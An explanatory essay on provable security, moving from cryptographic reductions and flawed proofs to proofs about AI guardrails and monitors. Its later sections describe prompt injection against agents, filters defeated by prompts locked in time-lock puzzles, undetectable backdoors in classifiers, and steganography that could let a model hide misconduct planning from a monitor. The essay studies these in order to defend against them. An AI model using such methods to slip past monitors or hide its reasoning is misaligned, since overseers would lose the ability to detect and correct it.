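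The usual definition of security for encryption is a game between an attacker and a referee, which turns the threat model into exact rules. The referee picks a secret key. The attacker may ask for the encryption of any messages, and then submits two messages of equal length. The referee flips a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and returns the result, called the challenge. The attacker may ask for more encryptions and then has to say which message was encrypted.

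An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. The attacker's advantage is the distance between their chance of being right and 1/2, so an attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.25. The scheme is secure in this game if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. This is a strict standard, because an attacker who could learn even one letter of a message, or tell a "yes" from a "no", would win.

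The proof also needs a hard problem, a task that experts believe nobody can do in a reasonable time, such as reversing certain mathematical functions. For a cipher such as AES, the task is to distinguish its output from random numbers. Let F(k, r) be a function that takes a secret key k and a 128-bit input r and gives a 128-bit output. A tester gets a sealed box that contains either F with a random key or a table with an independent random output for every input. The tester may try any inputs and must then say which the box contains. The tester's advantage is the probability of saying "F" when the box contains F, minus the probability of saying "F" when it contains the table. If every realistic tester has a negligible advantage, F is a pseudorandom function.

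### A reduction step by step

In a simple encryption scheme built from F, the sender encrypts a 128-bit message m by picking a fresh random r and computing c = F(k, r) ⊕ m, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. The sender transmits r and c. The receiver, who knows k, computes F(k, r) and adds it to c in the same way. The two copies of F(k, r) cancel, leaving m.

Suppose that a program A wins the encryption game with probability 1/2 + ε after seeing q encryptions besides the challenge. The following program, B, uses A to find out what is in the sealed box:

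1. B runs A and plays the referee, although it has no key. When A asks for the encryption of a message, B picks a random r, feeds it into the box, adds the output to the message and gives A the result together with r.
2. When A submits its two messages, B flips a coin and encrypts one of them in the same way.
3. If A then names the right message, B says that the box contains F. If A names the wrong one, B says that it contains the random table.

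If the box contains F, A is attacking exactly the scheme it can break, so it is right with probability 1/2 + ε. If the box contains the random table, B has added a fresh random number to the chosen message. The result is also random and reveals nothing about the message, so A can only guess. The exception is when the r in the challenge matches an r from another encryption, because A could then work out the number that B added. The chance of a match is at most q/2^128, so A is right with probability at most 1/2 + q/2^128.

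B's advantage is the difference between these two probabilities, and rearranging gives

ε ≤ (B's advantage) + q/2^128

If A sees a trillion encryptions (about 2^40), the last term is 2^−88, which is negligible. If A were right 75% of the time, B would be a tester with an advantage of almost exactly 0.25 and would take hardly longer to run than A. So if no such tester exists, neither does such an attacker. AES needs a small correction because, under one key, it never gives two inputs the same output, whereas a random table occasionally does. The correction adds about 2^−49 to the bound for a trillion one-block messages.

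The argument doesn't depend on how A works, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no amount of testing can do. However, it covers only attacks within the game. If somebody flips a bit of c on its way to the receiver, the same bit of the message flips, so a thief who knows the layout of a bank transfer can change the amount. The proof is still correct, because tampering doesn't count as a win in its game.

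### Fewer things to scrutinise

Goldreich's main argument for proofs is that the attacker acts after the designer has finished, and does something the designer did not anticipate. It therefore makes little sense to assume that attackers will use any particular strategy, and he thinks the only defensible assumptions are about their computing power. This deals with the problem behind Schneier's law, but only for attacks that the security game covers.

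Goldreich argues that proving a scheme secure from an unproved assumption is better than assuming the scheme is secure, because simple assumptions are much easier to judge. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Intuition suggests that this is impossible for any interesting statement. But most people find it easy to believe that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and if such functions exist, so do zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems.

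Reductions also concentrate the work of cryptanalysts. Every failed attack on AES is evidence for the security of all the schemes with a good reduction to it. Koblitz and Menezes, the best-known critics of such proofs, agree in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that a proof can rule out some kinds of attack and so free testers to look for others. But many schemes then depend on the same assumption, which is why the lattice results of 2026 worried people about several standards at once.

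This division of labour works only if people study the assumption. Koblitz and Menezes complain that designers increasingly invent a new hard problem to suit each scheme. Cryptanalysts have little reason to work on such a problem, because if they solve it, the designers can point out that the scheme remains unbroken and prove it secure from a slightly different assumption. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai warned that the field could end up assuming that the scheme itself is secure, which would make the proof worthless.

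### Tightness

In the reduction above, B is almost as fast and almost as successful as A. Cryptographers call such a reduction tight, but many reductions are much less efficient. Koblitz and Menezes measure the loss by dividing each algorithm's running time by its probability of success and comparing the results. If A takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and B takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′, the tightness gap is (T′/ε′) / (T/ε).

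The proof for Full Domain Hash, a simple signature scheme, shows how a gap can arise. The signer hashes the message and then inverts a function f on the result, which only the signer can do. Anyone can check the signature by applying f to it and comparing the result with the hash. B's task is to invert f on a given value y. The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, which returns a random value for each new input, and B supplies these values. For most messages, B picks a signature first and computes the hash from it, so it can provide any signatures A requests on those messages. For one message, B gives y as the hash. If A forges a signature on that message, the forgery is the answer B needs. If A requests 2^60 hashes, B has chosen the right message in only about one of every 2^60 attempts.

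Suppose reversing f takes 2^128 operations. The reduction then shows only that forging a signature takes at least 2^128 / 2^60 = 2^68 operations, which is within reach of a large organisation. To guarantee 128 bits of security, the designer has to choose an f that takes 2^188 operations to reverse. If f is the RSA function, which underlies the oldest widely used public-key system, the key must be more than twice as long.

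A better proof can shrink the gap without changing the scheme. Jean-Sébastien Coron showed that, for RSA signatures, the loss depends on the number of signatures the attacker obtains rather than the number of hashes they compute. An attacker can compute hashes privately but has to get signatures from the signer. If 2^30 signatures is a realistic limit, a problem with 158 bits of hardness is enough.

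Some gaps do reflect real attacks. A proof for a single user often loses a factor equal to the number of users when many people use the scheme, because an attacker may be satisfied with breaking into any one account. With a billion users, a guarantee of 128 bits of security falls to about 98. Koblitz and Menezes cite attacks on several schemes that are faster by this factor.

According to Koblitz and Menezes, standards bodies generally ignore gaps when they recommend key sizes. Their most extreme example is a theorem that relates the average difficulty of one lattice problem to the hardest cases of another. For one reasonable choice of sizes the gap is 2^504, so the theorem guarantees nothing at those sizes. MQDSS, a signature scheme in the second round of NIST's post-quantum competition, had a proof that described only how security grows as keys get longer. Its designers aimed for 128 bits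 of security and chose a key size based on the best known attacks on the underlying problem. In August 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2^95 operations, which did not contradict the proof. A loose proof is still some evidence that a design has no gross structural error, but it is poor evidence that a particular key size is secure.

### Wrong proofs: OAEP and OCB2

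A reduction supports trust in a finished product only if the proof is correct, the game matches the real situation and the assumption is true. Each of these conditions has failed in practice. An assessor who is 95% sure of each and treats them as independent can be about 86% sure that all three hold.

Applying RSA directly to a message is unsafe, because an attacker who suspects that the message is "yes" can encrypt "yes" and compare the ciphertexts. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, which uses two hash functions to mix the message with random bits before applying RSA. It also adds a row of zeros, and the receiver rejects any ciphertext that does not decrypt to a message with the zeros in place. Cryptographers widely believed that they had proved OAEP secure with any function that is hard to reverse without a secret key. OAEP became the industry standard for RSA encryption.

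The relevant game is stricter than the earlier one because the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge, both before and after receiving the challenge. B therefore has to supply decryptions without having the secret key. It can do this because A can hardly build a valid ciphertext without computing the two hashes, and B supplies all the hashes. B can look up which inputs A used and read off the message.

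In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup pointed out that B's lookup can fail once A has the challenge. The referee computed hashes to make the challenge, and A may be able to alter the challenge into a new valid ciphertext that reuses one of them. A never asks for that hash, so B has nothing to look up. The original argument did not distinguish A's hashes from the referee's, and it covered only attackers who lose access to decryption before the challenge arrives. Shoup also proved that no standard reduction could fill the gap for hard-to-reverse functions in general.

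Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, repaired the proof by assuming that even a certain part of the function's input is hard to recover. For RSA, this is equivalent to the usual assumption, so RSA-OAEP itself remained secure. Shoup remarked that it was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

The repaired reduction is far from tight, because B may have to try RSA on every pair of inputs, one to each hash function. If A uses each function 2^50 times, B may need 2^100 RSA computations. Nobody thought the 1,024-bit RSA keys then common would withstand that much work anyway, so the proof gave little assurance about them. Boldyreva (2009), in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, likewise judged the guaranteed level of security "not very high" for practical key sizes.

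OCB2 fared much worse. Rogaway published it in 2004 as a fast way to encrypt a message and attach a tag that exposes tampering. It came with a proof and entered an international standard in 2009. OCB2 adds a secret number, the mask, to each block before applying the cipher. It adds the mask again afterwards for ordinary blocks, but not for certain special ones. Rogaway had proved this method safe as long as nobody applies both variants to the same input, since comparing the two outputs would reveal the mask. But the proof for the complete scheme overlooked that an attacker can send a doctored message whose last block makes the receiver violate this condition.

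Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found the error in 2018 while rereading the proof for educational purposes. They thought it was minor and tried several times to repair it, because they believed the design was sound. They instead found an attack that needs only one encrypted message and a few additions, and always produces a forgery. Within three weeks, other researchers had extended it to read encrypted messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combines the attacks and shows how to repair the scheme with one extra addition per message. The attacks work whichever cipher OCB2 uses, so even a strong cipher such as AES does not prevent them. They do not work on the earlier and later versions, OCB1 and OCB3.

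In January 2019, the committee responsible for the standard announced that OCB2 "should no longer be used" (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2019). Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", with some justification. For 14 years, OCB2 had a security proof by one of the most respected people in the field, even though the scheme could be broken with pencil and paper.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten other flawed proofs for schemes of practical importance. Going by publication dates, six of them stood for at least seven years before anyone published the error. Authors and reviewers work to conference deadlines, and the proofs are usually in appendices that reviewers do not have to read. We can't estimate what share of proofs are wrong, because nobody has checked a random sample. But the list does suggest that a proof's age is weak evidence that it is correct unless somebody has read it closely.

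### Wrong models and wrong assumptions

A correct proof does not protect against a real attacker who can do something that the game leaves out. Games most often leave out side channels, which leak information through timing, power consumption or error messages. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, has repeatedly been vulnerable to side-channel attacks.

In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined encryption with a tag that detects tampering was secure, and assured readers that current implementations were safe. The proof left out the padding, which is filler added to make a message a whole number of blocks long. Two years later Brice Canvel and three colleagues altered encrypted messages and timed how quickly the server rejected them. The server took slightly longer when the padding was correct, because it checked the tag only after the padding had passed. By repeating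 this with many alterations, an attacker could work out part of the message.

The 2006 revision of TLS removed most of the timing difference. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the revised method secure in a game where all errors look alike, and warned that the result might not hold if attackers could tell errors apart. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan exploited the small timing difference that remained. The 2018 version of TLS dropped this method of encryption.

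Sometimes the proof describes a slightly different protocol from the one in the product. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on an elliptic curve, and each displays a six-digit number for the owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of this procedure. In his version the devices computed the number from the complete points, but real devices used only one of each point's two coordinates. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could change the other coordinate unnoticed, and that in a quarter of attempts both devices would adopt a key the attacker knew.

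Koblitz and Menezes think the search for one formal game that covers every side channel is hopeless. Some theorems allow for leaks by assuming, for example, that the attacker learns at most half the bits of the key, but no manufacturer can guarantee that limit. The practical remedy for a wrong formal model is to test the finished product by attacking it.

Some assumptions behind security proofs have turned out to be wrong. In 2013 three cryptographers proposed the first version of a tool called a multilinear map, and others quickly designed a range of protocols around it. Researchers then refuted all four variants of its main assumption. In another case, designers claimed at least 80 bits of security for an encryption scheme based on a new problem about quadratic equations. Cryptanalysts recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameter sizes and 30 minutes for another.

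An assumption behind a security proof can turn out to be false even after many years. In 2001 Claus Schnorr pointed out that his method for signing a message without seeing it would be safe against an attacker who runs many sessions at once only if a problem about linear equations was hard. Twenty years later, Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues found a fast way to solve that problem. SIKE's security proof also relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. Even then, a proof is useful because it shows cryptanalysts which problem to work on.

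### The Koblitz–Menezes dispute

*Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007), which circulated as an essay in 2004, argued that the mathematicians' style of theorem and proof is often of limited relevance to security and leads to confusing and misleading papers. Goldreich says he told the journal that it should publish the essay only as a position paper. Koblitz and Menezes would not change the title to say so, and the editor added a preface instead.

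Goldreich called their claims "utterly wrong" in his reply. The dispute intensified in 2007, when Koblitz criticised theoretical cryptographers in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), a blog post by the theorist Luca Trevisan, linked to letters of protest from Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Krawczyk. In *My take on the Koblitz affair*, Aaronson (2007) joked that computer scientists should feel honoured to receive the contempt that mathematicians once reserved for physicists.

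Despite the insults, the disagreement is substantive. When somebody breaks a scheme that has a correct proof, Goldreich blames the definition. He thinks the remedy for a poor definition is a better one, and that mistakes in proofs are a reason to apply the method more carefully. Koblitz and Menezes answer that users never see the definition, only hear that a scheme is "provably secure" and take that to mean nobody can break it. Experts have talked this way too. Koblitz and Menezes quote Shoup, who later found the gap in OAEP, as saying that a proof essentially rules out "all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined".

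Koblitz and Menezes also disagree with Goldreich about random oracles. Although they are critics of proofs, they trust the random oracle model more than he does. No real hash function is a random oracle, and theorists have constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes note that these schemes are all contrived and that nobody has found a natural one in more than 20 years. They conclude that the idealisation is fairly harmless, and add that some schemes designed to avoid random oracles are more complicated and more exposed to side channels. Goldreich replies that what looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another, as happened with attacks that use decryption requests. He accepts the model as a sanity check, but would otherwise abolish it or at least attach a strong warning to it.

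The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both dislike the phrase "provable security", and both want authors to state how much a reduction loses. Neither has good data on whether proofs have made cryptography safer. Goldreich says that schemes built on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and proofs, but he gives no figures. Koblitz and Menezes list many failures but have no comparison group. OCB2 supports both sides, because its proof probably discouraged people from attacking the scheme, but somebody found the flaw because there was a written proof to reread.

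### Machine-checked proofs

When reviewers don't read a long proof, a computer can check it. Someone writes the scheme, the game and the assumption in a formal language, and a program checks that every step of the proof follows. *SoK: Computer-Aided Cryptography*, by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, surveys this work, which covers software as well as designs. Some tools check that a program computes exactly what the design specifies, and others look for certain side channels.

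Machine checking is a good remedy for wrong proofs. Part of the trouble with OAEP was a step that people had asserted without proof, which a checker would have rejected. A checker would probably have caught the error in OCB2 as well. To use the result about masks, the author would have had to prove that the scheme always meets that result's condition, and it does not.

A checker cannot verify that the game matches the real world, so it would have accepted Lindell's version of Bluetooth. The newest version of TLS received unusually thorough study, including a partly automated, machine-checked proof, a separate automated analysis and proofs by hand. But in March 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on one of its options that makes a device misidentify the party it is communicating with. They explained that automatic tools can give incorrect or incomplete proofs if the underlying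 model does not capture all the assumptions.

A proof checker also can't establish whether a theorem is worth having. A machine-checked proof for an earlier version of TLS covered about 5,000 lines of code, but it ignored timing attacks and gave no figures for calculating a security level. In 2006 researchers announced that a program had essentially reconstructed the proof for Full Domain Hash. Koblitz compared the program's version with the original and concluded that the program, which ran to 14,800 lines, had formalised an intuitive argument and produced no reduction. People still have to compare the definitions and assumptions with the product. This takes much less reading than checking the whole proof, but it requires knowledge of how the product works as well as the mathematics.

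## Proofs about AI filters and monitors

The hardest part of proving that an AI monitor is secure is defining what it must prevent. In the encryption game, the attacker wins by naming the message that the referee encrypted, so nobody can dispute the outcome. A guardrail is supposed to stop harmful answers, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and reasonable people disagree about which answers qualify. For example, a list of cleaning products that react with each other can protect one household and endanger another. A proof requires replacing "harmful" with a mathematically defined property.

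Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, avoid this by treating a policy as any fixed set of forbidden texts. Their theorems apply whatever the set contains, but someone still has to choose it. Developers usually write policies in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing systems typically ask a language model to translate the policy into formal rules, and that nobody checks the translation. A program could then enforce the rules perfectly and still allow what the policy's writers meant to forbid.

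Researchers have therefore mostly proved narrower properties, such as that a small change to an input cannot change a classifier's verdict, or that an agent's secrets cannot reach an outsider. These properties are possible to prove because they are defined without reference to harm, but proving them does not show that a monitor catches harm, which is what people want it to do.

### Certified robustness

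An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A certificate guarantees that no change below a stated size will alter the verdict on a particular image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a certificate from any classifier. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and the most common label is the verdict.

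The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The verdict cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of the bell curve lies below that point, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or shift 1,000 pixels by about 0.03 each.

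The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the attacker's version. Moving the image a distance d moves its cloud by d, so the two clouds largely overlap when d is small compared with σ. The classifier gives the top label to 99% of the original cloud. At worst, the other 1% lies entirely on the side toward which the image moves, and the top label still keeps a share Φ(2.33 − d/σ) of the new cloud, where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This share stays above one half until d reaches 2.33σ, which is 1.16. No classifier with the same starting probabilities could do worse, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design, and for attacks not yet invented.

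Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so testers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If all 100,000 copies in a sample get the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives an R of only about 1.9. More noise allows a larger R but makes the image harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5, but only 12% against changes of size 3. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% between those two settings.

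This kind of guarantee means much less for text. Language models read text as separate units called tokens, and a word like "bleach" can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. The bell-curve noise used on images therefore doesn't carry over to text, as Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Researchers mask or swap words instead. For example, the method in *CluCERT* (2025) replaces random words with similar ones and takes the most common verdict, which can certify that changing a few words will not alter the result.

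Somebody who wants to misuse a chatbot can write a completely new request instead of changing a few words. Small changes can also alter what a text means, whereas shifting 1,000 pixels in a photo of a cat by 3% still leaves a photo of a cat. If a user deletes "never" from "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", the guardrail may well need to change its verdict. A certificate also shows only that a verdict is stable, so if the classifier wrongly passes a request, the certificate guarantees that it will wrongly pass similar ones too.

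*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a certificate closer to a guardrail's job. The method, erase-and-check, protects against an attacker who disguises a harmful request by adding tokens to it. The filter checks the full text and every version with some tokens erased, and blocks the text if any version looks harmful. One of those versions is the original request, so the filter will catch the disguised request if it would have caught the original.

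The method needs 21 checks if the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, but 166,751 checks for a 100-token text if the attacker can insert three tokens anywhere. Each check can also raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check and independent errors, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless requests. Running time is the method's main limitation, though its accuracy on safe prompts also falls as it erases more. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests.

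### Guarantees by design

An agent that reads email or web pages may come across text that an attacker wrote for it. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in such text, for example by sending the user's files to the attacker. Filters catch some injections, but a designer can also limit what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) follows the guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

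The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text and can only return values to the program, such as a date or an address. Every value carries a label that records where it came from and who may see it, and the system checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. An instruction injected into the untrusted text can corrupt a value but should not be able to add a step to the program.

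CaMeL came without a proof of this. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work, and they describe gaps in the tracking. The labels follow what a program does with a secret, but a program can also reveal a secret through a step that it skips. The code that runs the program can reveal whether the policy blocked an attempt. Each result reveals very little, but the code can retry freely, so repeated attempts can leak the whole secret bit by bit. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is benign, as Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, so it does not protect against misuse by the user.

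Microsoft's system FIDES tracks labels in a similar way. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues show that such tracking can enforce a precise property called explicit secrecy. If two copies of the agent's stored data differ only in their secrets, explicit secrecy requires that any one sequence of operations has the same effect on the public data in both copies. An agent violates this if it pastes a salary into a public message, but not if it sends "See you at ten" only when the salary is above a certain figure, because the message itself contains no secret. Anyone who knows how the agent decides can still learn something about the salary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their model also excludes leaks through timing.

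A stronger property, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the secrets. Costa and colleagues decided against it because it would effectively forbid an agent from making any public call after reading secret data. Garby and colleagues proved a version of it for a small programming language used to write agents, and checked the proof with a program called Lean. In their version, changing the secrets cannot change the probability of any public result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. In 1,296 attacked runs on a benchmark of simulated banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two attacks. If the theorem's assumptions held, those two attacks must have done something the theorem allows.

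Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also considers noninterference too strong a requirement. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times violates it, even though sharing those times is the assistant's job. Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker cannot use it to distinguish any two values of the user's data that the attacker could not distinguish using the twin.

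Dongol's main theorem is that every plan is relatively secure, whichever instructions the model obeys, if the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injected instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The theorem assumes that each injection produces a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing. The proofs, which also cover 25 small example agents, run to about 31,600 lines in the proof checker Isabelle.

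The guarantee limits what an agent can do. For example, an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message cannot reply to it. A monitor that blocks everything is also relatively secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its work. The definition also permits some serious leaks. If the twin lets an attacker check one guess at a password, an injection that reveals the whole password counts as secure, because for any two passwords there is a guess that would have distinguished them. The theorem does not apply to agents that choose each step as they go, because they have no fixed plan for the twin to follow.

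These designs assume that the user is honest and the untrusted text is hostile. A control protocol has to assume that the model itself may be hostile, which leaves only part of the protection. Explicit secrecy still holds because the tracking does not depend on the model's intentions, though it permits indirect leaks that a hostile model could use deliberately. However, FIDES counts an action as trusted if no untrusted data influenced it, so a harmful action that the model came up with itself would count as trusted. To stop such a model, somebody has to write explicit limits on what the agent may do. As *SPA* (2026) notes of systems with richer policies, the guarantee then depends on every hand-written policy being correct and complete.

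### Filters with less computing power than the model

Other theorems establish what filters cannot do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, study a filter that tries to block harmful prompts. The filter has less computing power than the model it guards and cannot see the model's internals. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a set of disguised prompts that make it produce harmful output. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell these disguised prompts from the innocent ones.

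The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers invented these puzzles to keep messages unreadable until a later time. Anyone can open one by doing a set amount of computation, but nobody can do it much faster, even with many computers at once. If an attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, a model with enough time can open it, but a filter that runs for much less time finds nothing unusual in the prompt. The proof is a reduction showing that a fast filter that recognised these prompts would also break the puzzles. The proof works for any definition of harm, so it avoids the obstacle that limits the positive results.

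A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, even filters with somewhat more computing power than the model. However, it applies only to harm that takes far more computation to detect than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues' example of an answer whose harm is hard to judge is a complicated business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. The theorem does not rule out a filter that looks for harm a competent reader would recognise.

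Ball and colleagues' proof shows that an external filter that uses little compute can't be guaranteed to protect every possible model. It doesn't show that filters must fail on the models companies use, because it relies on a model built specifically to find locked requests and open them. Capable models do carry out long computations on a prompt, so the weakness is plausible, but a theorem about one constructed model doesn't establish how common it is.

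The condition on speed is also strict. Such theorems usually cover only filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the model takes and ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take fewer than about a million. Ball and colleagues point out that companies' filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, but even a filter a tenth of the model's size would be far outside that range, unless cryptographers assumed a harder puzzle.

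The theorem about prompts does not rule out stronger monitors. A monitor with as much computing power as the model could open whatever the model can open, and one with access to the model's internal computations could read the request after the model has opened it. Neither is guaranteed to catch harmful requests, because the monitor still has to recognise them as harmful.

Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed resources for capability. This goes well beyond their theorem, which is about the running time of a single filter, not how a company divides its budget. The paper's original title, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), was an even broader claim, and the published title is more accurate.

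### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A company that has another firm train its monitor may want to check it for a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets anyone with a secret key change the monitor's verdict by altering an input very slightly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical check will find one.

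In the first case, the buyer can only send inputs to the classifier and see the results. If secure digital signatures exist, a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no buyer with realistic computing power can find an input on which the altered version behaves differently from the original. The backdoor responds only to something like a valid signature, which the classifier can check but nobody without the key can produce.

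More surprisingly, a buyer can have the classifier's full description and its training data and still be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor. This stronger result covers only certain simple learning methods, including a kind of network with one hidden layer, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems, some of them about lattices, are hard. The supplier follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Like the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, these numbers look random to everyone except the person who chose them.

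The result also limits what anyone can certify. Even if some training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a supplier could make a backdoored version in which a slight change to any input would alter the verdict, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier around the one the buyer receives and certifying the new one, in which added noise masks small triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest smoothing as a remedy but warn that the buyer must know how large the trigger's changes can be, because a supplier who knows the noise level can plan for larger ones.

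A buyer could also supply the random numbers for the training and demand a proof that the supplier ran it as agreed. This suits only a buyer who needs the supplier for computing power and not for designing the training. The signature-based backdoors can survive a little extra training afterwards, so the buyer cannot rely on that to remove them.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data has much less power. If a training procedure can learn the trigger rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no setting gave a backdoor that worked for the attacker but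 defeated the defender. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and there may be none before the first attack.

Goldwasser and colleagues' result for a buyer with full access concerns inspection before a trigger arrives. It leaves open whether a monitor could detect something odd in the model's internal computations when a trigger arrives, and that question may matter more for a control protocol.

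### The debate on formal guarantees

Sceptics of formal guarantees often cite the limits of computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and let all the others run. This is because a program might do something dangerous only after finishing some other computation, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every computation, whether it will finish. Amer and colleagues extend the argument to texts in general. If a model can produce any text and no algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids, every guard that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

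The mathematics is sound, but "cannot be verified" is too strong a conclusion, because a guardrail does not have to judge every program correctly. It can approve the programs it can verify and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. Even if it wrongly blocks infinitely many texts, this may matter little, because nearly all of them will never occur. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and raises false alarms as rarely as one likes, although no general method can construct it. They add that a perfect guard exists in principle for any model with a limit on the length of its answers, and models in practical use have such limits.

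*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) separates finding a proof from checking one. The agent must attach to each tool call a proof that the call complies with an agreed contract, and a checker refuses any call without a valid proof. The system therefore does not need to determine whether an arbitrary call is safe. The agent's intentions do not matter, because a proof's validity does not depend on who found it. If the agent cannot find a proof, the task may fail, but the agent still cannot break the contract, provided the system's description of the tools is accurate.

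The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how much of safety can be written into a contract. Much of it can be when the harm lies in an agent's actions. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees every action and can stop it will perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, such as payments to new accounts. But if the harm lies in a text that the agent delivers, the monitor has to judge the text, which again requires a definition of harm. Formal guarantees therefore look much more promising for agents with narrow jobs than for guardrails on a general chatbot.

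Whether a worst-case theorem matters in practice depends on who is attacking. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, a million uses will bring about 50 successful attacks, however accurate the guard is on ordinary traffic, so a guarantee that covers the worst case is valuable. The impossibility theorems currently matter less in practice, because attackers rarely need something as elaborate as a time-lock puzzle when simpler methods work, as they did hundreds of times in FAR.AI's tests of Grok and Gemini. Developers can use these theorems to decide what not to promise, but the theorems are a poor guide to how a particular filter will fail.

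The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is seeking theorems about what AI systems can hide from a monitor and which protections are possible in principle, through a call for research titled *Information Theory and Cryptography*. One open problem is whether backdoors that go undetected even under full inspection can be planted in ordinary networks, since a known method needs a network with an unusual mathematical structure. Another is to find a class of models that defenders can protect against backdoors even though no efficient algorithm can learn the models from examples.

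The call also covers steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text. A model that could do this might plan misconduct in a chain of thought that looks harmless to a monitor. The methods with the strongest cryptographic guarantees usually need more sequential steps than a language model performs internally, so it is unclear whether a network could learn them or whether training would reward it for doing so. UK AISI also wants to know whether paraphrasing a model's text would destroy hidden messages, and how to confirm a weak sign of a hidden message when many such signs are false alarms.

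## Retests of published machine-learning defences

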